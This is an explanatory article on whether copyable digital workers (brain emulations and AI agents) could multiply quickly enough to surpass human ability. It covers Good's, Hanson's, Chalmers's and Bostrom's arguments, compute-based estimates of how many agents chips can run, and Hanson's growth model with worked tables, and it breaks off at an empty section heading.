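# Copyable digital labour, economic growth, and the claim that machines would quickly surpass human ability

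## The argument from copying, and the growth theory it uses

Digital labour is work that computer programs do in jobs that people would otherwise hold. A digital worker is one running copy of a program that can do such a job. One kind is an emulation, or em, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Another is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own and that engineers build without modelling anyone's brain.

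It takes about twenty years to raise and train a person, but the owner of a trained program can add another worker in the time it takes to copy a file to another computer. Since the 1980s, some computer scientists, economists and philosophers have drawn large conclusions from this difference. The argument is that if factories can make computers quickly, and each computer can run a trained program that does a worker's job, then the number of workers can grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and machines as a whole would soon far exceed what people can do. Whether this follows is partly a question about minds and partly one for growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises and how fast.

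### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the inference runs like this:

1. Machines reach human ability: some program can do most jobs about as well as a trained person.
2. One more copy of that program, with a computer to run it, costs far less than raising and training one more person.
3. A copy earns more than it costs, and the surplus pays for further copies, so the number of copies grows exponentially.
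4. Enough copies, running fast enough, soon do what humanity cannot.

The claim that machines would quickly surpass human ability is older than the argument from copying. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument doesn't depend on copying, because a single line of machines, each designing its successor, would be enough.

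The artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff introduced copying to the discussion in 1985, when he considered a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers. The economist Robin Hanson gave the fullest early treatment of its economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson supposed that scientists learn to model small pieces of the brain long before they understand how a whole mind works. They could then move a brain onto a computer without knowing why it works, much as a programmer ports software to a new machine. An upload (his word for an emulation) needs no childhood or schooling, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories produce brains and bodies, if someone pays for them.

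Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she expects the copy's wages to support a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own brain and body, because it can repay the loan if it earns enough. A few lawyers who reason this way will keep copying themselves until pay for contract law drops close to the lowest wage any one of them accepts. Total wealth still rises. Hanson's uploads are cheap and may be fast, but they think no better than the people whose brains they model.

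Hanson kept to that position afterwards. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) turned the idea into a formal model, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of copied workers. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up: manufacturers can make workers faster than families can, the price of computing falls faster than the economy grows, and a bigger computer industry improves computers sooner. Hanson pointed out that none of these requires machines to become more intelligent than people.

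Philosophers mostly took up Good's line of thought instead. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it with three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will soon follow it, and that AI++ will soon follow AI+, so there will be AI++ unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence, and he observes that past a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not make them more intelligent. Copies matter only indirectly in his account, because emulations on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might discover some other way to build AI+ much sooner than people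 would.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) combines the two lines of thought. They counted duplicability among the advantages of machine minds. The first such mind may take long research, but each further one requires only copying the software, and the population can grow to fill the available hardware. Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, also listed copyability, classing it with the advantages that digital minds would have in co-operating. The most widely read version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

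### Where critics reject it

Those who reject step 1 deny that a machine can match human ability. Chalmers collects the best-known arguments for this view. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, while Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus leave open the possibility that the brain is a non-computational mechanism, and that engineers might build such a mechanism too. John Searle and Ned Block, who are often listed with these critics, object instead that a program could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Even if they are right, the argument from copying still holds, because an employer pays for the work whether or not the worker has a mind.

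Step 2, the low cost of a copy, depends on prices. Nobody disputes that duplicating a file is cheap, but running the copy takes chips, electricity and often a body or some other means of acting on the world. A critic can argue that these will stay expensive for a long time.

Hanson raises many of the objections to step 3 himself. Copies multiply only as fast as people can arrange loans, build hardware, teach the copies new jobs and find work for them. Most people learn a job by working beside others who already do it, and a fast mind with slow colleagues gains little from its speed. Governments may ban copying. Each new lawyer also competes with the existing ones, so the earnings meant to pay for the next copy shrink as the copies multiply. Hanson expected the expansion to stop either when no capable upload thinks another copy worth making at the going wage, or when wages reach subsistence,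 the point at which a poorer upload would work so much worse that it could not cover its costs. He thought that selection would weaken the reluctance to copy, since uploads willing to work for little would leave the most copies, but this would not stop wages from falling.

The objection to step 4 is that more workers, or faster ones, do not necessarily amount to greater ability. According to Chalmers, Good's version depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. It could fail through diminishing returns. If a 10 percent gain in one generation of machines led to a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent, which is too small to count as an explosion. Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible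 because small differences in human design ability seem to produce very large differences in what people design. He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will to build such machines, or active prevention.

A blunter form of the doubt, about the number of researchers, appears in the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group post that summarises one chapter of Bostrom's book. One commenter used four lists of important advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that extra scientists now achieve roughly nothing. The count is informal, and such lists may include a fixed number of famous discoveries per generation. Another participant asked whether science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep up its present rate of progress, which seems very unlikely. But the same participant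 described how experiments on graphene became harder with each one published, so that a simple result was available only once. If digital researchers face the same thing, each additional one will add less progress than the last.

### Three ways to exceed human ability

Bostrom's book distinguishes three meanings of "far exceeding human capability". A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. By Bostrom's definition, the group must also vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, as Leo and Pablo note in *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, a difference usually compared to the one between humans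 and other animals.

Copying directly produces collective superintelligence, and better hardware may produce speed superintelligence. Neither produces quality superintelligence unless the copies discover how to build it. The claim that copies would soon outnumber people and the claim that they would soon outthink them therefore need separate support.

The difference between speed and numbers matters in practice. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who thinks and types at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra members help a group when it can split the task into parts and do them in parallel, but this requires more communication. A group can also contain people with different knowledge and methods, which helps when the right approach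 to a problem is unknown.

Bostrom has a reply to this objection to step 4. The three forms of superintelligence differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks that each is good at now, but they have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually create the others. A large enough body of digital researchers might therefore invent a better mind. That is possible, but the original claim was that it would happen soon, and Bostrom's argument shows only that it could happen eventually.

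Much of the recent mathematical work also concerns the number of workers rather than the quality of their thought. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that in several models of AI improving AI, the quantity that grows is computational efficiency, which lets the same computers do more AI labour. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He treats the labour models as something of a lower bound, since machines able to do this research could also work on becoming more intelligent.

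A population of one million digital workers would need to double 13 times to pass eight billion, roughly the number of people alive. That would take 13 years if it doubled yearly and 13 months if it doubled monthly. How soon digital workers would outnumber people therefore depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes. Discussing what determines the doubling time requires a few terms from economics.

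### What one more worker adds

A production function is a rule that gives a firm's or an economy's output for each combination of inputs. For example, a workshop with K machine tools and L workers might make √(KL) units a day. With 100 tools and 100 workers, it would make 100 units a day.

If the number of workers doubles to 200 and the tools stay the same, output rises to 141. With 400 workers, four times the original number, output only doubles, to 200. Economists call this diminishing returns. When other inputs stay fixed, each extra unit of one input adds less output than the unit before. The amount that one more unit adds is called its marginal product. The 101st worker adds about half a unit a day, and the 401st adds about a quarter.

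When the workshop's tools and workers increase together, output rises in the same proportion. The workshop makes 200 units with 200 of each, and 400 units with 400 of each. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The same production function still has diminishing returns to workers when the number of tools stays fixed.

In a competitive market, a firm pays a worker about what the last worker hired adds, so copying stops when this marginal product falls to the cost of another copy. Suppose a digital worker costs the equivalent of a quarter of a unit a day, including electricity, rent and repayments on its hardware loan. With 100 tools, the workshop adds copies until it has 400. This is a small-scale version of the falling wage of Hanson's contract lawyers. If the owners can also add tools in proportion to workers, the marginal product stays at half a unit, every copy still earns twice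 its cost, and the workshop can keep growing.

An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output. Machine tools are accumulable, since a society that saves more can build more of them. Digital workers would be accumulable too, whereas human workers are not, or only very slowly and indirectly. Step 3 therefore requires both cheap copies and that the other inputs to production be accumulable, or at least replaceable by inputs that are.

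How replaceable they are is what the elasticity of substitution measures. Economists write it σ (sigma) and define it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. A high σ means that firms can easily do without one input by using more of the other. The workshop above has σ equal to 1. A standard production function that allows other values, with equal weight on tools and workers, is

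Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, and σ = 1 is the limiting case in which the formula becomes the square-root rule. The table gives the daily output of a workshop that keeps its 100 tools and adds only workers.

| Workers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 160 | 200 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |

At σ = 0.5, output cannot rise above 200 however many workers are added, because the tools limit it. At σ = 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. The value of σ alone can determine whether copying has a modest effect or an enormous one, and that value is hard to know in advance for an economy full of digital workers.

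The number also depends on what is being substituted for what. Hanson argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that a person and a machine are substitutes in any single task, so there is little point in having both do it. Different tasks, however, are mostly complements: a better-designed car makes good selling and good transport more valuable. So digital workers might easily replace people in each job they can do and still be limited by the jobs they cannot do. Hanson thought that emulations would avoid most of this problem, since an emulated person would have roughly a person's abilities in nearly every task. He also stressed that much is at stake, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

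### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period, and exponential when it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. According to the historical estimates Hanson uses, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia and, more recently, about every 15 years. Those are rates of roughly 0.08 and 4.7 percent a year. Both are exponential, so exponential growth can be slow or fast.

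When the percentage rate itself keeps rising, the growth is super-exponential and the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known case. Ord puts the three patterns into one equation, here with N for the number of digital workers:

dN/dt = kN^p.

The left side is the speed at which N increases, and k is a constant. If p is 0, N increases at a fixed speed and growth is linear. If p is 1, the speed is proportional to N and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, doubling N more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

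Each pattern in the following table starts with 1,000 workers and reaches 2,000 after one year. In the last column p is 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Time in years | Linear: 1,000 more each year | Exponential: doubles every year | Hyperbolic: doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,500 | 2,830 | 4,000 |
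| 1.75 | 2,750 | 3,360 | 8,000 |
| 1.875 | 2,875 | 3,670 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,024,000 | no finite value |

The exponential and hyperbolic counts are the same at the start and end of the first year, so those two figures can't show which pattern is which. Eleven months later the hyperbolic count is several times the exponential one. At two years it has no finite value, because the doubling times of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular.

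Chalmers quotes a forecast with the same arithmetic that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, once proposed. In this forecast, computers double in speed every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers run on those computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series ends after four years. Yudkowsky later disowned the argument. Its weak point, visible in the table, is the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of work as the last.

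Copying alone produces exponential growth. If each digital worker earns enough in a year to buy one more, the number of workers doubles every year for as long as the earnings and the price stay the same. The doubling time shrinks only if something else improves, for example if hardware gets cheaper or programs do more work on the same machine. Growth theory uses its equation for research progress to study whether a growing body of researchers can sustain such improvements.

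A shrinking doubling time does not guarantee a singularity either. Suppose that successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the length of each being 12 months divided by its place in the sequence. Growth keeps speeding up, but the total time has no upper limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord draws attention to this class of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity, because the usual equation, with its fixed power of N, leaves it out. Because of that omission, anyone who uses the equation will find a singularity wherever growth is faster than exponential.

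Real quantities do not reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models thinks they do. Exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens when it meets a limit, and hyperbolic growth would flatten too. The height of that limit then matters more than the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth that lasts only eighteen months might still raise a quantity by many orders of magnitude, or it might stop being hyperbolic after two doublings.

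## What one more digital worker costs

A trained program is a file of numbers called weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so nearly the whole cost of another digital worker is the cost of running it. Step 2 of the argument requires this cost to be low, which depends on how much computation the worker uses and the price of that computation.

### From chips to workers

The number of digital workers that an owner can run follows from three quantities:

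workers = computing power in use × software efficiency ÷ computation per worker.

Computing power in use is the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out each day. Computation per worker is the number of operations a reference program needs to do one person's daily work. Software efficiency compares the program in use with the reference program, so a program that does the same work with half the operations has an efficiency of 2. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. An owner can double the workforce by doubling the number of chips or by halving the operations each worker needs.

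Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has estimated how many digital workers OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could run on the hardware it had in about September 2025. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of roughly 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data loads, so Epoch AI assumed they reach only 5 to 30 percent of their top speed. That gives about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, takes roughly 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second calculation, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, gives about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion.

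The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's other approach uses software tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a programmer an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

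The table puts these figures into the identity. GPT-5 is the reference program, so its efficiency is 1. Dividing 10^25 operations by 19 trillion tokens gives about 530 billion operations per token.

| Tokens for one day's work | Operations per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (pace of human thought) | 1.3 × 10^17 | 79 million |
| 800,000 (software tasks, low end) | 4.2 × 10^17 | 24 million |
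| 2.5 million (software tasks, middle) | 1.3 × 10^18 | 7.6 million |
| 8 million (software tasks, high end) | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's own median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls the calculation speculative, and it covers only tasks that the program can already do.

Earlier writers often estimated the number of digital workers by dividing computing power by the computation that a human brain performs. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate, OpenAI's chips would support only about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate. (Epoch AI puts the gap at 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.) The brain estimate is very uncertain, and an AI agent need not work the way a brain does, so the number of tokens that agents use seems a better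 guide.

If 480,000 chips support 7 million workers, each chip supports about 15. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so one worker's share of a chip costs perhaps a few thousand. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) used the brain estimate and arrived at about $15,000 of computing per worker. Both figures are near Hanson's guess that the millionth copy of an emulation would cost thousands of dollars or less.

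A customer who rents a digital worker can compare its price with wages. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 could do one of the hour-long programming tasks for $1 to $10, while a programmer might charge $50 to $100. Step 2 therefore already looks sound for tasks that the program can do unaided, though a job usually also includes tasks that it can't do alone.

### One training run, many copies

The developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At 1.3 × 10^18 operations per worker per day, the middle figure in the table, the same computation would run about a million workers for a year. If the training took 100 days, the chips that did it could then run nearly four million workers at once. The true number is probably lower, because chips usually perform fewer operations per second when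 they generate text than when they train a model.

The ratio is so large because training often runs trillions of tokens of text through the program and adjusts its weights along the way, while a day's work takes a few million tokens and no adjustment. So a developer that finishes a program able to do some job may not need to build up a workforce one worker at a time. It already has enough chips to run a large one, though it may want them for training the next model.

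Every copy can also share the benefits of training. If engineers use the experience of a few copies to improve the weights, all the others can get the improvement by loading the new file. But the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Developing a better worker can therefore become more expensive even as the cost of copying an existing one falls.

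### More copies or faster copies

An owner can use the same chips to run many copies or to run fewer copies faster, but halving the number of copies falls far short of doubling their speed. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When many agents use the same model, the chips can read the weights once to produce a token for each agent, a method called batching. The agents can share one copy of the weights, and each needs separate memory only for the record of its own task.

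Suppose a machine has 300 gigabytes of memory and can read 8,000 gigabytes a second. The weights take up 200 gigabytes, and each agent's record takes up one. If reading from memory is the only thing that takes time, the machine performs like this:

| Agents | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 210 | 38 | 381 |
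| 100 | 300 | 27 | 2,667 |

Cutting the number of agents from 100 to one makes the remaining agent about 50 percent faster but reduces total output by more than 98 percent. A 101st agent would not fit into memory. Even with 100 agents running, each produces text about three times as fast as a person thinks, assuming a person thinks at 380 words a minute.

To run an agent faster than this, the owner can divide the weights among several machines, which read their parts at the same time. The machines must exchange results for every token, and each exchange adds a delay, or latency, that more machines can't remove. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) combines the limits from arithmetic, memory, networks and latency in one model to find the batch size and division of work that give the highest speed at each cost per token. Past the point where batching is cheap, extra speed raises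 the cost per token, and eventually the owner can't get more speed at any price.

Forecasts therefore need to give both a number of copies and a speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power, mostly on specialised chips, to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is as much thinking time as 50 million people have at normal speed. But the two workforces are not interchangeable, because some work can't be divided among more workers. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that additional agents mostly help to solve many problems sooner, and help much less with harder ones.

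Hardware tests have begun to specify speed too. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve while giving each its output at a required speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 under one such requirement, though this is its own figure for a favourable case.

Each agent's record has become a large part of the cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, more than 85 percent of agents' tokens are text the system has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing this text takes little arithmetic, but the system has to keep it in memory. When the fast memory beside the processor runs out, operators can move some of this data to slower memory, as SemiAnalysis describes,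 but they then have to move it back quickly when it is needed.

### An agent is not yet a worker

Newer estimates start from fast memory because it limits both how many AI chips can be made and how many agents each chip can run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many chips the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 would equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They count one continuously running session of a model as an agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists their result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once, if they use the most capable models.

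A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Agents that never stop would therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million employees, more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, Li and Bye's central figure is 1.9 billion agents. The two results differ only because the chips run different models. Slow data-centre construction could delay the use of many of these chips.

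Comparing these figures with the 7 million workers of 2025 doesn't give a growth rate, because they measure different things. The earlier figure is an estimate of how much work the tokens from one company's chips amount to, while the later one is a count of hours across several companies' chips over three years. An hour of an agent's time may produce more than an hour of a person's, because agents are fast, or it may produce nothing, if the agent takes a wrong approach. Anthropic's September 2026 figure of about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform is also a count of agents rather than jobs done.

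Agents' results in direct tests of whether they can replace an employee are less impressive than their benchmark scores. In November 2026 Kelly Hong published results from testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows that a model can score very high on benchmarks without being the kind of digital worker the argument depends on.

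### How fast the factors have grown

Installed computing power is the easiest factor to track. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of AI chips from all major designers has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose roughly fourfold each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

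Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of only 2.6, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Arithmetic speed alone therefore now understates how many agents the chips can run. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's newer chips, which are much better at serving agents with long records. Li's index keeps the workload constant, so it is probably the closest available measure of how fast copies of an unchanged program could multiply.

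The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes weaknesses in that measure. The index reflects what the hardware could do in principle and leaves out software quality. In a check with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. If older chips came closer to their predicted output, real capacity grew by a factor of less than 4.6. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. It estimates that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200, but predicts that the next generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

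Software efficiency is harder to measure. According to trends collected in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training may add another factor of three. Both figures describe what it takes to reach a given ability, but the cost of running a model with that ability can fall at a different rate.

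Prices are closer to the cost of running a copy. A million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But the price per token can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same answer. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman for Epoch AI, accounts for the number of tokens used. It tracks the cost of reaching a given score on one of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, using the cheapest model that can do so at each date. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year.

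Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of a new level of performance falls 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost by a factor of about 75 and the second by a factor of about 5. The first company to reach a level may charge a premium until competitors catch up, though the study doesn't test this. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profits, which don't let the same chips run more copies. Developers may also train models to do well on these particular tests, and most customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears.

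The table lists the main rates. They overlap because better chips and better software both lower prices, so multiplying them all together would count the same progress twice.

| Quantity | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power, since 2022 | 3.3 times higher | 7 months |
| Capacity for running agents, 2025–2026 | 4.6 times higher | 5.4 months |
| Computation to train a model to a given level | 3 times lower | 7.6 months |
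| Cost of a given benchmark score, since 2023 | 13 times lower | 3.2 months |

### Rising computation per task

Cheaper computation would multiply workers at these rates only if each worker kept using the same amount of it. But the best models have grown larger, they produce more tokens of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may go through 20 to 100 rounds on a single task, as a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* explains. Much of the gain in efficiency therefore goes into better or longer work by each copy. The extra computation is useful because a cheaper program that fails at a job can't replace a worker. The cheapest copies and the most capable copies are therefore different programs, and forecasts of billions of workers usually refer to the cheapest.

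The price of a completed task also includes more than computation. Suppose an AI system attempts an hour-long programming task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $10 per million, and half of all attempts succeed. Computation then costs $5 per attempt, or $10 per success. If a programmer who earns $80 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, checking adds $20 per attempt, or $40 per success. A completed task therefore costs $50, compared with $80 if the programmer does it alone. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $41. Under these assumptions, which are invented but not extreme, better reliability would lower the cost far more than cheaper chips would.

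### The rate of multiplication

The world's AI chips could run a growing number of copies of an unchanged program with an unchanged workload. That number has recently doubled every five to six months, which is about 4.6-fold growth a year. If software efficiency also tripled each year, and the gain carried over fully from training to use, the number of copies of a given ability could grow about 14-fold a year, doubling in a little over three months. If owners also tripled the computation per worker each year by choosing larger models and longer reasoning, growth would fall back to 4.6-fold. Growth in the number of workers thus depends partly on whether owners prefer more copies of the current worker or a better one.

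So far, copies have multiplied largely because people have put more and more money into computing. Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI, but no budget can grow much faster than the economy forever. Chip factories and power plants also take time to build. Step 3 of the argument requires the copies to earn more than they cost, so that their earnings can pay for more computing.

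Li and Bye's revenue figures suggest how demanding that is. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. To sell even a fifth of the computing power in Li and Bye's main estimate at current prices, companies would need customers to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. So either demand must grow even faster than it has, or the price of an agent's time must fall, as the wages of Hanson's contract lawyer did.

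## Growth when labour can be bought like machinery

Suppose that a machine worker costs $50,000 and earns $50,000 a year after electricity, repairs and wear. If the owner spends half the earnings on more machine workers, the money set aside from every two workers buys a third within a year, and the stock grows by 50 percent a year. It doubles in 1.4 years if the owner reinvests continuously, or in 1.7 years if once a year.

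The growth rate here is a worker's yearly earnings, multiplied by the share the owner reinvests and divided by the worker's price. At a price of $5,000, closer to the cost of the chips behind one digital worker in 2025, the same earnings would let the stock grow by 500 percent a year. But earnings would fall as the copies multiplied, as they did for Hanson's contract lawyers, and halving earnings would halve the growth rate. How far step 3 of the argument holds therefore depends on how quickly earnings fall.

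### Hanson's model

In his 2001 model, Hanson took a standard account of economic growth and added workers that investors can buy. Yearly output is

Y = A·L^α·K^κ·M^γ,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, from factories to education, and A is the general level of technology. (Hanson's own letter for κ is β.) Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Hanson sets α at 0.25, κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Together they make 0.77, so doubling all three inputs multiplies output by only about 1.7.

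The model now counts labour as L = H + U, the number of human workers plus the number of machine workers. A machine worker does what a person does and no more. It costs the same as a unit of ordinary computing, and this price, P, halves every two years.

A computer that loses value quickly has to earn much more than the interest on its price. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $10,000 computer must bring in $500 a year to cover interest and, at first, about $3,500 a year to cover its loss in value. As long as a worker's wage is below this total, nobody buys machine workers, so computers only complement people and wages rise with output per person. Once wages reach the total, a machine worker is as profitable as an ordinary computer, and investors start to buy both. If wages rose any higher, investors would buy more machine workers until wages came down. Wages therefore fall with the price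 of computers, halving every two years.

The growth rate of output follows in a few steps. When a quantity is a product of powers, the growth rates of its parts add up:

g = g_A + α·g_L + κ·g_K + γ·g_M,

where g is the growth rate of output and the other terms are the growth rates of technology and the three inputs. Under steady growth the interest rate is constant, so other capital must grow in step with output, at rate g. Computers multiply faster. Together they earn a fixed share of output, while the amount each one must earn falls at the same rate as their price. If d is that rate, the number of computers grows at g + d.

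Without machine workers, labour grows only as fast as the human population, at rate n. Putting these rates into the equation and solving for g gives

g = (g_A + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − κ − γ).

When machine workers make up nearly all of the labour force, labour also grows at g + d, and the result is

g = (g_A + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − α − κ − γ).

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year and that population grows by 1.5 percent. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. Without machine workers, output grows by (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, it grows by (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45 percent a year, and doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows by 80 percent a year, doubling in about ten months.

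Hanson also considers jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers value the status of being served by a real person. A small sector of such jobs slows the boom but doesn't prevent it. If these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 and machines can do the rest, growth is 31 percent a year and output doubles every 27 months.

### Why falling prices matter so much

The formula can also show how much of the jump comes from machine workers and how much from cheaper computers. In the table below, only the case where prices halve every two years is Hanson's. The other figures come from putting different rates of price decline into his formula.

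| Price of computers | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.9% a year | 4.3% a year |
| Halves every four years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Halves every two years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halves every year | 5.8% | 86% |

Over nine-tenths of Hanson's 45 percent growth rate comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stopped falling, buying labour like machinery would add less than one and a half percentage points to growth. The falling price has little effect before machine workers arrive, because computers have an exponent of only 0.02. Afterwards it affects everything that workers do, and the exponent rises to 0.27.

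Because of diminishing returns, the formula would give no growth if technology, computer prices and the human population all stayed constant, however cheap machine workers were. Hanson's best-known figure is therefore better evidence that falling computer prices raise growth than that copying does.

The growth rate also depends on how strong the diminishing returns are. Hanson reports that if all three exponents are 20 percent higher, and general progress is slower so that today's growth stays the same, output doubles in less than six months instead of 18. His estimate is deliberately cautious in assuming diminishing returns, which he did partly to rule out super-exponential growth. He notes that growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns instead.

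Other assumptions in the model favour fast growth. Owners can produce and use new capital instantly, and it never wears out. Emberson and Roodman measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of achieving a given benchmark score. With that figure, the formula gives growth of about 300 percent a year, and the whole economy would double in under three months. No one could build power plants and chip factories that fast, however cheap it became to run a program.

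### Growth from copying alone

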